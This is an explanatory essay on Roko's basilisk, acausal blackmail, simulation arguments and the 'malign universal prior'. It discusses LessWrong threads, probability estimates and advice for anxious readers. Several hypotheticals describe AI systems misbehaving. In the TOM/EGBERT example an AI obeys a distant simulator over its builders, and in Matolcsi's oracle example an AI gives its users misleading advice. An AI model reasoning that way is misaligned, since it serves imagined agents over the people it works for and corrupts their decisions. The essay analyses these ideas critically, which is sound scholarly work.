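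Yudkowsky did not think this was conclusive, because he and others had challenged causal decision theory. The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the dispute. Two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory recommends it. But suppose the players are exact copies who are bound to make the same choice. Then the only possible outcomes are $10 each and $1 each, so it seems better to cooperate.

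Caspar Oesterheld describes one form of this reasoning, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. On this view, players should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent because doing so makes the opponent more likely to cooperate too. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and the cryptographer Wei Dai's updateless decision theory also let the copies cooperate. An agent using updateless decision theory picks the best overall policy rather than the best action at each moment, so it may keep a promise even when doing so is no longer worthwhile. It could carry out a threat for the same reason.

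LessWrong's entry shows how such a threat might work across time. Alice lives before Bob, but she is certain that he will exist and knows his program exactly. The program will do things she likes if she leaves Bob a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she doesn't, so she has a reason to leave him the money. If Bob used causal decision theory, she would know that he would never bother to punish her, and she could safely keep it.

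People know far less about any future AI than Alice knows about Bob. Yudkowsky argued that a blackmailer would most like to be believed without having to carry out its threat. If its victims can't tell a bluff from a real threat, it can get the same donations by bluffing. He wrote that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to be blackmailed in this way, even if they tried.

A simple calculation makes the condition exact. Let g be the agent's gain when a person obeys, and c the cost of punishing a person who doesn't. Suppose that people obey with probability r if the agent would really punish them, and with probability s if it is bluffing. Real punishment is the better policy only if:

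(r − s) × g > (1 − r) × c

If people can't tell the difference, r equals s and the left side is zero, so punishing people who disobey is a pure waste.

The condition also shows where the objection is weakest. One LessWrong commenter asked why the AI couldn't reason that torture slightly increases the probability that people will cooperate. The question is fair because g could be the agent's whole existence. If g were a million times c, and few people obeyed, r would have to exceed s by only about one in a million.

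But r can exceed s only if people's behaviour is connected with what the agent will actually do, and not just with what they imagine. Someone who reads about Roko's AI will be equally frightened whether or not an AI ever punishes anyone. So Yudkowsky's objection holds only if human guesses about such an agent have almost no connection to its behaviour. That is plausible for an AI that hasn't been built, but nobody has proved it. The connection could also be negative, since people who could foresee real torture might join Roko's mob.

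A victim who never gives in also removes the incentive, because r and s are then both zero. In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky thought it obvious that agents should accept trades that benefit both sides and ignore blackmail. He has since described a similar policy for dividing $10 with someone who demands $6 and threatens to leave both sides with nothing if refused. He would agree slightly less than five times in six, so the demand would earn slightly less than $5 on average. Since he considers $5 the fair share, the other person would gain nothing by demanding $6.

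According to LessWrong's entry, nobody has formally worked out how to guarantee freedom from blackmail. Nobody has shown that agents using the newer decision theories would give in to it, either. Yudkowsky also said he was withholding other objections in case somebody found a way around the ones he had given, so readers can't judge how good the withheld ones are.

The incentive objection doesn't apply to every imaginable agent. An agent that enjoys torturing copies of people needs no other reason to do it. The simulators in *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* punish people because they fear that their own simulators will punish them if they don't. We have no reason to believe in these particular agents, because no evidence singles them out. Dave can't say the same of the AI in front of him, but he can still doubt that it would use its computing power for torture after he has refused.

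### Advice for frightened readers

Roko mentioned that one person at the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, had suffered terrible nightmares about the idea. Raymond Arnold (2023), in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, wrote that LessWrong's moderators still heard about once a month from a new user worried by Roko's argument or a similar one. Acausal extortion is blackmail by an agent with no causal contact with its victim. Other users would explain why it doesn't work, and the worried person would reply with a special case the explanation hadn't covered.

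Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, came to think that no amount of explanation would satisfy these people. They seemed caught in a loop in which anxiety sent them looking for another rebuttal and the search kept them anxious. He advised them to find something else interesting to think about, get some sleep and exercise, and see friends, rather than try to understand the subject so thoroughly that they stopped being afraid.

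Someone who needs to talk about it could ask a friend for one or two serious conversations, explaining that the aim is to be able to move on. For persistent, intrusive thoughts, Arnold suggested a psychiatrist or therapist. He guessed that depression or anxiety needing medical help would be relevant in more than 30% of cases lasting longer than a month. A commenter added that a therapist can help without understanding decision theory.

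Arnold called all this his first guesses, and he had not seen anyone who was really worried stop worrying. But he knew roughly 100 people who took the underlying theory seriously and got on with their lives. One commenter, who had thought about such threats for around ten months, recognised the loop, but part of the post, which was meant to calm people down, made the subject a bit scarier for them.

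The post also argues that people shouldn't think about these threats if doing so is dangerous, and that worrying is mostly a waste of time if it isn't. This is a reason to stop thinking about the threat, but it doesn't show that obeying is pointless. Someone who believed that giving away all their money would keep them safe could accept the argument and still want to pay. To answer that person, Arnold relied on Yudkowsky's 2014 objection. He added that making a specific deal with a future AI would require simulating it in great detail, not just vaguely imagining it, and that he would want at least a planet-sized brain to do so.

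Another commenter agreed that AIs probably can't extort humans in this way, but was "pretty worried" about what happens after people develop advanced AI. The argument that humans are safe depends on their ignorance, and far more capable agents might understand one another's programs as well as Alice understands Bob's. An AI acting on humanity's behalf might then face threats that could never work on a human. It could adopt a policy of refusing blackmail, but nobody has proved that this would be enough.

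Arnold accepted that this was a legitimate subject for research but doubted that a distressed reader should take it up. He compared the urge to wanting to text an ex at two in the morning, and wrote that acting on it is probably a good idea only once you have stopped wanting to so badly.

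## How likely is it that a given agent is the one targeted?

The five claims behind a simulation threat describe one imagined agent. To judge how likely someone is to be a target, we have to start from all the minds that might exist, including those nobody has described. We give each kind of mind a share of the prior probability, and these shares make up the prior mass over possible minds. We then ask how much of that mass belongs to minds that would simulate the person and punish the copy for the act in question.

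### Adding up the minds

For any given act, the probability of being a target is a sum with one term for each possible mind m:

Σ P(m) × P(m simulates you) × P(m punishes the copy) × P(m does so over this act)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The table shows the calculation for someone who refuses to donate to a certain project. The figures are invented and, for simplicity, assume that exactly one powerful mind will exist.

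| Kind of mind | Prior weight | Simulates this person | Punishes the copy | Does so for not donating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about people | 0.30 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Indifferent to people | 0.69 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Makes threats against people | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹⁰ |

The total is about 1 in 10 billion. Nearly all of it comes from the last row, even though those minds have only 1% of the prior. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on how common threatening minds are and what they would do. People frightened by a particular story tend to skip this calculation. They picture a mind that exists, simulates them and punishes them for refusing, which amounts to setting all four probabilities to 1.

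In early 2026 a worried LessWrong user asked the forum for one clear reason not to fear such threats. Another user guessed the probability was about 1 in 10 billion, give or take a factor of a hundred. The worried user thought that responding to the threat would change the probability of something significant happening by more than 1 in 1,000, perhaps more than 1 in 100.

The first user doubted that enough of anyone's brain state would survive for an AI to recreate them, and thought the AI would have to be angry to bother with punishment. The worried user answered that a copy only has to be good enough not to notice that it is a copy, and that the AI would need a reason, not anger. So they disagreed about the second and third factors in the calculation, and neither had evidence for putting a number on either one.

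There is some reason to think the second factor is small. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who argues that simulating a distant civilisation is an inefficient way to reach an agreement with it, because writing out arguments or proofs about what it would do takes far less computing. This applies to minds that want to bargain, but a mind that really means to punish copies still has to run them.

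### TOM and EGBERT

A LessWrong commenter invented an example in which the target is an AI. People on Earth build an AI called TOM. Somewhere else in the multiverse, a superintelligence called EGBERT, which has never had contact with Earth, runs a trillion simulations of TOM. TOM comes to suspect this. Since the copies outnumber the original by a trillion to one, TOM concludes that it is probably a copy and should do what EGBERT wants.

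The commenter asked how TOM could know that EGBERT exists or what EGBERT wants. He also asked why TOM should obey EGBERT rather than EGBERT-2, which also runs a trillion TOMs but wants something different. More than 14 years after Roko's post, he had not seen anyone give coherent answers.

TOM has never observed EGBERT, so it could believe in EGBERT only because of a general theory, such as modal realism, the view that every possible world exists. If that view is true, EGBERT-2, EGBERT-3 and countless others with conflicting demands also exist. EGBERT's existence is then certain, but TOM still has to work out what share of the worlds contain a mind like EGBERT, which is the prior weight it was missing.

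One reader suggested that TOM could learn what EGBERT wants by picking up hints, as people do with someone who won't speak plainly. The commenter replied that the original TOM can't receive hints because nothing EGBERT does can reach Earth, and the copies can't either because their experiences must exactly match the original's. A copy that received a real hint would know it was in a simulation. EGBERT could then control that copy directly, but would lose its influence over the TOM on Earth.

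In a separate exchange, someone worried about threats from distant aliens argued that the demand could be anything. An alien might want a person to flush a straw down a toilet at three in the morning, because a long chain of accidents would then lead to something it valued. The reply was that this isn't much of a blackmail attempt if the victim has no idea what the blackmailer wants. The last factor in the calculation is tiny for any particular act, because the alien could be demanding any of a vast number of other acts.

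### Counting the copies

The trillion copies still seem to count for something. Let w be the weight of the worlds in which EGBERT runs its copies, relative to the weight of the worlds that contain an original TOM, and let N be the number of copies. If we count copies across worlds, the original has a weight of 1 and the copies have a combined weight of wN, so TOM's chance of being a copy is:

wN / (1 + wN)

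Turchin uses the same weighting in *Back to the Future*, where he recommends multiplying the number of copies in different branches of a quantum multiverse by the probability of each branch. The table gives the results for a trillion copies. The last column assumes that extra copies don't make a world more probable, so the chance is w / (1 + w).

| Relative weight w | Chance of being a copy, counting across worlds | Chance if copies don't count across worlds |
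|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.5 | 10⁻¹² |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.999 | 10⁻⁹ |

In the middle column, TOM goes from almost certainly original to almost certainly a copy as w rises from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁹. Nobody can tell two values that small apart by intuition. A trillion copies have the same effect as about 40 bits of evidence, so TOM is probably a copy if the prior odds against EGBERT's worlds are less than about 40 bits.

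*You are (mostly) a simulation* (2015), a LessWrong post, makes this argument with larger numbers. It supposes that a universe could hold 10⁶⁰ simulated copies of the reader's mind, and that such universes are five trillion times rarer than ours. On these figures, wN is about 2 × 10⁴⁷, so the reader is almost certainly simulated. The post offers no evidence for the figure of five trillion. One commenter asked its author to rewrite it without the word "measure", his term for the weight of a universe, because many readers would find his use of it unclear and imprecise.

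The figure also has to reflect what fraction of the universes with huge computers fill them with copies of this particular person. Suppose a simulator makes a trillion copies of one person, picked at random from the roughly 100 billion who have ever lived. The chance that it picks the reader is 1 in 100 billion, so on average it makes only ten copies of the reader.

Imagining even more copies does not necessarily make the argument stronger, because worlds with 10⁶⁰ copies need their own probability, and there is no reason to assume it is the same as for worlds with a trillion. Pascal's mugging raises the same question of whether the probability falls as fast as the stakes rise.

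TOM could also be a copy without being under threat. If TOM had a 0.999 chance of being a copy, but only one copy in a million were run by a mind that punishes refusal, TOM's chance of being one of those copies would be about one in a million. One participant in the 2026 exchange thought that most simulations of people might be run by minds that like people, since those minds would get something they value from running them, whereas an extorter would rather use the computers for something else.

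Turchin also assumes that hostile AIs are very rare and would arise from unlikely mistakes, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign in a benevolent AI's goals. Most people are not suffering intensely now, and he argues that this is evidence that hostile AIs don't control most observers. If 99% of observers were in torment, a random observer would have only a 1% chance of an ordinary life, so living one is strong evidence against that scenario. It is much weaker evidence against a scenario in which 50% are in torment. It is almost no evidence against being one of EGBERT's copies, because they would live just as the original does until they refused.

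The commenter who invented TOM accepted that if copies of TOM outnumbered originals, TOM should take this into account. He thought the most its builders could do was give it evidence that they, not EGBERT, had made it.

### Should copies in other worlds count?

The last column of the table follows from a restriction in Elga's paper about Dr. Evil. Elga's rule of equal confidence applies only to people in the same possible world. It applies to Dr. Evil and his duplicate because both exist, whichever of them is reading the message. It doesn't cover how to divide confidence between a world with EGBERT and one without it, and applying it there would be the step Elga calls absurd.

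In Elga's main argument for the rule, researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps and toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. Al and the duplicate wake up in identical states. Suppose Al then learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. Elga argues that Al should still think heads has a 10% chance, because it is as if the researchers had let only one of the two wake up, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. Someone was going to wake up in this state either way, so Al learns nothing about the coin from waking up.

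If Al's confidence that he is Al is a, Bayes' rule then requires:

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)) = 0.1

The only solution above zero is a = 0.5, so Al should think it equally likely that he is the duplicate.

Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, argues that Elga's reasoning relies on the same mistake people make in the Monty Hall puzzle. A game show contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three, but many people see no reason to switch because they ignore how the host chose which door to open. Weatherson objects more generally that rules of equal confidence tend to produce incoherent views in some paradoxical cases. If either critic is right, TOM can't even assume equal chances among copies in its own world.

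People who count copies across worlds usually rely on the self-indication assumption, which treats your existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers like you. Under the self-sampling assumption, you instead reason as if you were a random one of the observers who actually exist. The middle column shows the results under self-indication and the last column shows them under self-sampling, if EGBERT's world and TOM's are competing hypotheses about which world is real and we compare only observers with TOM's experiences. Turchin adds that updateless decision theory may give different results, because it compares the overall consequences of policies rather than the chances of being each copy.

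If EGBERT's universe and ours are both real parts of a single multiverse, they belong to the same possible world in Elga's sense, and his restriction no longer keeps their copies apart. TOM would get the copies back, but it would also get those run by EGBERT's rivals.

### Opposed threats

Elga describes a contest between opposing threats. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with brains in vats, each in the same mental state as his own, and arranging for them to suffer if they ever surrendered. With 200 such brains, the message from the Philosophy Defense Force would leave him about 99% confident that he was one of them and 0.5% confident that he was the duplicate, so he should refuse to surrender. If the force then made 5,000 duplicates, he would be about 96% confident that he was one of those and should surrender. Elga found it uncomfortable that the fate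 of the Earth could depend on this "brain race".

Elga's characters can count the brains. With imagined threats nobody can, and the comparison is the same as for Pascal's mugger. Let p be the probability of punishment if one refuses, and q the probability of punishment if one obeys. If either punishment would cost S and obeying costs c, then obeying is worthwhile only if:

(p − q) × S > c

Suppose obeying means giving away £100, and someone considers the punishment as bad as losing £50 billion. This person puts p at 10 in a billion. Ignoring opposed threats, they calculate that obeying is worth £500, so they pay. Then they think of minds that would punish people for obeying, and put q at 9 in a billion. The difference is 1 in a billion, which makes obeying worth only £50, so they keep their money.

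The threats in this example don't cancel out, but the opposed threat still changes the decision. The result is also very sensitive to small changes in q. If q were 7 in a billion, obeying would be worth £150 and the person would pay, but if it were 11 in a billion, obeying would be harmful even if it cost nothing. As with the mugger, nobody can estimate p and q precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

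We can easily imagine minds that would contribute to q. A rival AI might punish people for helping its competitor. Another mind might punish people who give in to threats, in order to discourage threats. One participant in the 2026 exchange added an entity that tortures people for wasting time on such ideas and another that rewards them with coupons for unlimited free ice cream. He asked why anyone would fear only the first story they had heard.

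This didn't comfort the person worried about aliens. If one alien punishes people for ordering chocolate ice cream and another punishes them for ordering vanilla, they suffer whichever they order. This is a reasonable point, since opposed threats don't reduce the level of danger. But if p and q are equal, switching flavors doesn't reduce it either. Whether the level is worth worrying about depends on the targeting sum. A mind would also gain little by threatening people who take its rivals equally seriously, since they have no reason to do what it wants. The incentive objection to carrying out threats therefore applies here too.

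### Are some threats more probable than others?

The worried user's best reply was that the opposing threats are not equally probable. Almost any AI with a goal is more likely to achieve it if it exists, so an AI that rewards people for helping to create it or punishes them for not helping is a more natural idea than one that punishes people for creating it. The same user developed this point in April 2026 in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*. Unlike Pascal's mugger, who could come from anywhere, the minds behind this threat must originate on the same planet as the person considering it, perhaps within a few decades. Facts about this planet could therefore make one threat more likely than its opposite.

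This is a good objection to anyone who says that all imaginable threats cancel exactly. But an opposed threat can come from a second AI that also wants to exist, not only from one that wishes it had never existed. Two such AIs make opposite demands whenever helping to build one makes people less likely to build the other. The worried user thought the threat would remain if a single AI ended up in control of everything. Even then, people today don't know which AI that would be, and each possible winner would want something different from them.

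The user also suggested that the AIs without human values might act together. They all want to exist and don't mind hurting people, so perhaps they could agree on a common threat. A second participant answered that these AIs probably differ from one another as much as they differ from AIs that care about people. They may seem like natural allies only because we know so little about them.

The worried user replied that two slightly different AIs might see themselves as nearly the same being, so that helping one would also help the other. The second participant pointed out that if a person can only alter an AI slightly, the AI has no reason to threaten that person. The worried user thought the AI might still care about tiny changes in its chance of controlling the future, but then whichever AI lost out would care about them too.

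They also argued about how much anyone can predict. The worried user compared a superintelligence to Stockfish, a chess program that plays better than any human. People can't predict its moves, but they know that it will usually give up a pawn rather than a queen. The second participant replied that we have a good theory of chess and a lot of experience with it. The worried user answered that the rules alone show that queens are worth more than pawns. That seems right about chess, but nobody knows the rules by which superintelligences would make or refuse threats.

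Another argument was that Roko's AI is perhaps more likely to be real than a rival that punishes Roko's followers, because many more people have heard of it. The worried user called this best-known version of the threat a Schelling point, an option that people independently settle on because it is the obvious one.

The second participant answered that a story's prominence among humans, who mostly have no idea what such minds would be like, has very little effect on which minds come to exist. Those minds will depend on how AI development goes, so fame barely changes P(m) in the sum. Fame is also weak evidence. People retell frightening stories whether or not they are true, so the likelihood ratio is close to one.

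The worried user agreed that fame has little effect on which AIs exist but thought it might affect what they do, since an AI might choose to carry out the threat that people already know about. This version of the argument concerns the later factors in the sum and is harder to dismiss. But fame could also make the threat less useful, because most people who have heard of Roko's AI don't intend to obey it.

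The person who wrote the April post wanted proof that the threat was impossible, because a sufficiently painful punishment seemed to outweigh everything else. A reader replied that a harm has to be likely enough as well as extreme, so showing that p is greater than q does not by itself justify obeying.

### Choosing how to weight the minds

The targeting sum needs a prior weight for every possible mind, and the simplest choice is to weight them all equally. One participant in the 2026 exchange supposed that there were at least 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities on each side, so a person and a distant simulator would each be a negligible fraction of the possibilities the other might consider. He concluded that even the smallest amount of thought about the threat would not be worth the effort, and he called worrying about one such simulator an extreme case of privileging the hypothesis.

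The worried user objected that this assumes every possibility is equally likely. Equal counting also gives different answers depending on how the possibilities are divided (partition dependence). In the exchange about aliens, someone counted three kinds of world: those where a god rewards us whatever we do, those where a god punishes us whatever we do, and those with no god. Counting these equally gives a two in three chance that things are good or neutral, and a one in three chance of punishment. The person meant this to be reassuring, and added that the lack of evidence for any god made the neutral worlds much more likely. But the same method gives some possible punishers a probability of one third and others one part in 10¹⁰⁰.

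A complexity prior avoids that kind of counting. It penalises threats against a named individual, because picking out one of the eight billion people alive takes about 33 bits. A general rule such as "punish everyone who refuses" doesn't incur that penalty. But "punish everyone who obeys" is about as short, so simplicity gives little reason to expect p to be much greater than q.

An AI with exactly reversed goals might differ from the original by only one changed sign in its program, like the mistake that Turchin imagines. It might then be hardly more complicated than the original, although the worried user thought it would be much more so. A complexity prior could therefore give the two AIs nearly the same weight, even though people would try hard to build one and avoid building the other.

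The weights also depend on the choice of programming language. Some simulators might try to exploit a complexity prior so that they can influence whoever uses it.

We could instead weight minds by how likely they are to come about. For AIs built on Earth, this seems the best of the three approaches, because it uses what we know about who builds them, what the builders want and what tends to go wrong. The worried user was right that human engineering doesn't sample randomly from all possible minds, but this doesn't necessarily make threats more likely. The second participant guessed that AIs with roughly human values would be the largest single group, though perhaps not a majority. Developers are trying to produce such values and may partly succeed, while their failures would produce AIs with many different goals.

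That was only a guess, and the worried user expected such AIs to be unusual. Someone who weights minds by their origins has to forecast how AI development will go, and people with different forecasts will assign different weights. They also have to decide which origins to include. Considering only AIs built on Earth leaves out EGBERT, but including other universes requires estimating how often minds like EGBERT arise in places whose history nobody knows.

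## Could simulators have a large share of the prior after all?

Nobody knows how often minds like EGBERT arise in other universes, but the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that they may have most of the probability under one well-known prior. He started from very short computer programs and worked out what some of them would contain, rather than starting from a threat or a particular simulator.

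His subject was the universal prior, the complexity prior applied to every possible program. To predict what a camera will record next, we keep every program whose output matches the recording so far and average their predictions, giving shorter programs more weight. Running time doesn't affect the weight, so a program that runs for billions of years before it prints anything counts as much as an equally short one that finishes at once.

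One program that matches the recording simulates our universe from the beginning and reads out what reaches the camera. We can call this the honest program. Christiano's argument is that a different kind of program may be shorter:

1. A short program simulates a universe with simple laws for long enough that intelligent life evolves and spreads.
2. The inhabitants work out their physics and see that a short program could describe their universe. They realise that their own behaviour therefore affects the universal prior.
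3. They work out which parts of their universe a short program would be most likely to read its output from, and take control of those parts.
4. They simulate other universes and look for people who use the universal prior to make important decisions.
5. They write out the data those people have already seen, so their program keeps matching it. When a decision matters enough to them, they write a false prediction that leads people to do what they want.

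People who accept the argument call the universal prior "malign". *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) illustrates the third step with a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. We could control what this program prints by moving iron. The program is too long to have much weight, so beings who wanted influence would look for places to write that a shorter program could read.

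The shortest description of a recording could involve describing another universe, odd as that may seem. Xu compares this to an awkward programming language in which programmers must type every letter ten times, except after a command that runs normally typed text as Python, a standard language. For nearly every task, the shortest program in the awkward language is that command followed by Python code.

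### Comparing the two programs

Xu estimates the length of the manipulators' program using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. He allows about 4 bytes for the rules, 8 bytes for a starting pattern on an 8-by-8 grid, and 2 bytes to specify where to read the output. He rounds the total to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate, because nobody has found an 8-by-8 pattern that leads to intelligent life.

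He then points out that someone making an important decision would have data containing at least a million bytes of information, so the manipulators' universe takes up very little of the total. But the honest program has to account for the same data, so we still have to compare the total lengths of the two programs, however small a share that universe takes up.

Both programs have to single out our universe, so we can leave out the bits for that. The honest program then needs L bits to pick out this camera from everything else in our universe. The manipulators' program needs A bits for their own universe and C bits for where to read the output. It also needs T bits to pick out this camera from the targets they want to influence. If they divide their efforts equally among 1,000 targets, for example, each gets a thousandth of the weight, which costs ten bits. The manipulators' program is shorter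 if:

A + C + T < L

The table uses Xu's 128 bits for A + C and an invented figure of 400 bits for L.

| Whose camera it is | T | A + C + T | Shorter program |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of a thousand targets | 10 | 138 | Manipulators', by 262 bits |
| One of a trillion targets | 40 | 168 | Manipulators', by 232 bits |
| No easier to pick out as a target than as an object | 400 | 528 | Honest, by 128 bits |

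In the first two rows, the manipulators would have practically all the weight. But at the top of Xu's range, A + C would be 8,000 bits, and the honest program would outweigh them in every row. So the conclusion depends on a number that Xu can't estimate to within a factor of ten.

T can be smaller than L because the universal prior contains no assumption that the data belong to anyone. Cole Wyeth (2025) explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* that the data could just as well come from the inside of a star or a random dust cloud. The honest program needs bits to rule those sources out, while manipulators who care only about decision-makers never consider them.

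Xu adds that manipulators would concentrate on people whose version of the prior, meaning their choice of programming language, favours the manipulators' universe. He guesses that this applies to between one in a million and one in a billion universes, which saves 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in 1,000 is important, ignoring the rest saves another ten. But many civilisations might not try to manipulate anyone. Christiano answers that if only one in 1,000 did, that would add only ten bits.

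### Who the targets would be

If Christiano is right, the manipulators would not pick their targets at random. They lose their influence after a false prediction, because their program stops matching the data once people see what really happens. They can fool each user only once, so they would save the lie for a decision with very large consequences. The most likely target is someone easy to single out, such as the first person in a universe to base a crucial decision on the universal prior.

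That description doesn't fit a frightened reader of Roko's post, who isn't using the universal prior and probably isn't deciding the fate of a civilisation. These beings also exert influence differently, by corrupting a forecast, and have no power over someone who doesn't rely on it.

Wyeth describes a version closer to a simulation threat, in which the beings simulate an important decision-maker and change the simulated world just after the decision. Someone who suspected this might try to guess what the simulators would punish. But there are few short descriptions, so few moments can have one. Wyeth argues that moments worth interfering with would therefore become rare, and a decision-maker who kept seeing no interference would eventually learn not to expect it, though this could take many years.

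The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that being an unusual person is extra evidence of being in a simulation. He writes that, on the standard simulation argument, Donald Trump should be about as confident as a janitor in Des Moines that he is in a simulation, even if simulators will make far more copies of Trump. If Carlsmith is right, influential people have less reason to worry that they are simulated than the number of copies suggests.

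### Could the beings control the output?

The inhabitants of a program can't see what it prints. One critic argued that they could not send a message on purpose, because they would have no way to know whether a given event makes the program print a 1, a 0 or nothing. The critic also thought most inhabitants would oppose the plan, since a false prediction might lead whoever was running their universe to stop.

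Christiano replied that the inhabitants could try many methods at once, such as building enormous structures or running physics experiments at extreme energies. Each method would work under only a tiny share of the possible rules for reading the output, but the honest program has the same problem, because only a tiny share of rules would pick out one camera on Earth. This is a fair answer to the claim that control is impossible, but it leaves open which share is larger. Christiano is confident that the manipulators' share is larger, but he has not calculated it.

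Another objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then starts making false predictions must be longer than one that only predicts correctly. Xu answers that the program contains only the laws and starting state of a universe. The inhabitants decide to lie for their own reasons, so nobody has to write the lie into the program.

Xu takes two other objections more seriously. Simulating other universes would use computing power that the beings might prefer to spend on something else, although those with a great deal of it might still choose to run the simulations. Beings with different aims might also cancel out one another's influence. Xu replies that weight falls so fast with length that the simplest such universe may outweigh all the others. If a hundred universes had equal weight, the beings in each could act with a probability of 1% and gain, on average, a hundredth of the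 resources at stake, which might still be worthwhile if those resources were vast.

Xu also notes that the problem might prevent itself. If reasoners everywhere conclude that the universal prior is dangerous, nobody will use it for important decisions, so nobody will gain anything by manipulating it.

### Could they do the computation?

In a post listed under LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, the user nostalgebraist asked in August 2024 how beings inside a program could search other universes for users of the universal prior. No program can compute that prior, so these beings can't compute it either, and can't exactly simulate anyone who uses it.

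The beings might look for people who use a computable approximation. But people with decisions to make can't wait billions of years for an answer, so a practical approximation would favour fast programs. It would give little weight to a program that has to evolve a civilisation before it prints anything useful, because such a program is extremely slow. On nostalgebraist's account, the beings can influence the universal prior, but the only people they can simulate use faster methods, which the beings can't influence.

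Timing is also a problem. If the approximation did run the manipulators' universe, an exact simulation of its user would have to contain a slower copy of the manipulators. They would not learn which of their messages the user read until long after they had sent it.

Defenders answered that the beings don't need an exact simulation. An adviser can guess what will impress a government without building a copy of it. Some chess programs find good moves even though they assume both sides will play at random later in the game. Some useful methods also don't favour fast programs. Physicists, for example, accept theories whose full consequences would take far too long to compute.

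Nostalgebraist replied that a small approximation error sometimes changes the whole result. The layer of air next to an aircraft's wing is very thin, but engineers who leave it out of their calculations get the forces on the wing badly wrong. The same might happen when approximating a prior that contains beings who are approximating that same prior. Nobody in the discussion had a formal model that could settle this. The doubt doesn't refute Christiano, but his fourth step still needs a supporting argument.

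### The oracle and the aliens

David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, gets a similar result without needing anyone to compute the universal prior. He imagines that humanity has built an oracle, a superintelligent AI that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. When neighbouring aliens demand territory, people ask the oracle whether, ten years later, the president is more likely to approve of having gone to war or of having given in.

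Humanity would almost certainly win the war. But the oracle reasons that simulating a single oracle at a turning point in history takes little compute, so most oracles in its position are probably simulated. The most likely reason to run these simulations is to influence real oracles. It also estimates that most civilisations have values closer to the aliens' than to ours. It therefore expects the simulators to show it a disappointed president if it recommends war, and it predicts that giving in will turn out better.

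Matolcsi thinks the universal prior adds little to this story. The prior weights simulations by how briefly they can be described instead of by their number, which helps if the universe is infinite and counting them no longer works. A review posted under Xu's essay also concludes that the problem is not specific to the universal prior and could affect any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations, treats its own observations as what needs explaining, and can work out what kinds of civilisation are common.

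Matolcsi's oracle goes wrong partly because people asked it for a probability when they needed an expected value. Suppose the oracle has a 99.9% chance of being in a simulation, but the decision matters a billion times as much if it isn't, because the future of real planets then depends on that decision. The real case contributes about a million times as much to the expected value as the simulated case, so the oracle should give almost the same advice as it would if simulations didn't exist.

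While writing the post, Matolcsi thought he was probably in a simulation, perhaps one that would end when he finished. He would not have bet $100 on it, though, since the money would be worthless if he won. He advises readers not to change their behaviour because of the argument. His reasoning works for people who want to do good in the world, but he admits that he has no good answer for someone who is purely selfish. This gap matters because people frightened by a simulation threat are often afraid for themselves.

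### Carlsmith's bookshelf

Carlsmith's version of the simulation argument concerns the prior directly. He first considers a simpler version, in which our descendants will run many simulations of the 21st century and we can't tell whether we are in one. Those simulations would get details wrong, and none would contain the exact set of books on his shelf. He can see his books, so it seems he isn't in any of those simulations.

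He thinks this reply is too easy. If it worked, a random speck of light in someone's vision would also prove that they were not in a simulation, provided that no simulation reproduced the speck.

To explain what is wrong with it, he imagines choosing his priors before birth with the help of a guardian angel called Bertha. She describes a world with one original 21st century and nine simulated ones, and shows him a photograph of a bookshelf that exists in one of the ten. Nothing about the books indicates whether they are in the original or a simulation, so he gives each of the ten possible locations the same prior. When he is later born and sees the bookshelf, he learns nothing that favours one location over another. If he gives 5% to the shelf being in the original century, he must give 45% to it being in one of the nine simulations.

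Carlsmith's principle is that "structurally similar" worlds containing the same observations deserve comparable priors. This is a good reply to someone who expects a future full of simulations but is sure of not being in one, but it doesn't show that worlds with these simulations are likely. Someone who gives 0.1% to the first arrangement and a total of 0.9% to the other nine satisfies the principle and still has 99% left for worlds without these simulations.

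The principle also has a strange implication. Suppose a government permits only simulations of squid-people. We are not squid-people, so we seem not to be in one of these simulations. But a world in which humans simulate squids has much the same structure as one in which some other animal simulates humans, who wrongly expect to simulate squids. Carlsmith thinks we should treat this case like the bookshelf, though perhaps with less confidence.

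He remains wary of the argument, mainly because there is no agreed way to measure structural similarity. He gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If all lengths are equally likely, the chance that a cube's side is less than half a foot is 1/2. If all face areas are equally likely, it is 1/4, and if all volumes are, it is 1/8. Large numbers can also outweigh any doubt about similarity. If each simulated arrangement were a million times less probable than the original, a trillion of them would still be a million times more probable in total, much as the mugger in Pascal's mugging can offset a small probability by naming larger stakes.

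### Does this privilege the simulators?

Christiano has reasons for his simulators, whereas the Largeville detective had none for naming Mortimer. If we weight programs by length, and if short programs contain beings who want this kind of influence and can exert it, then those beings have a share of the prior whether or not anyone has thought of them. Carlsmith also argues from a general principle about priors. Someone who privileges a hypothesis lacks this kind of reason, so a critic of either argument has to say which premise is wrong.

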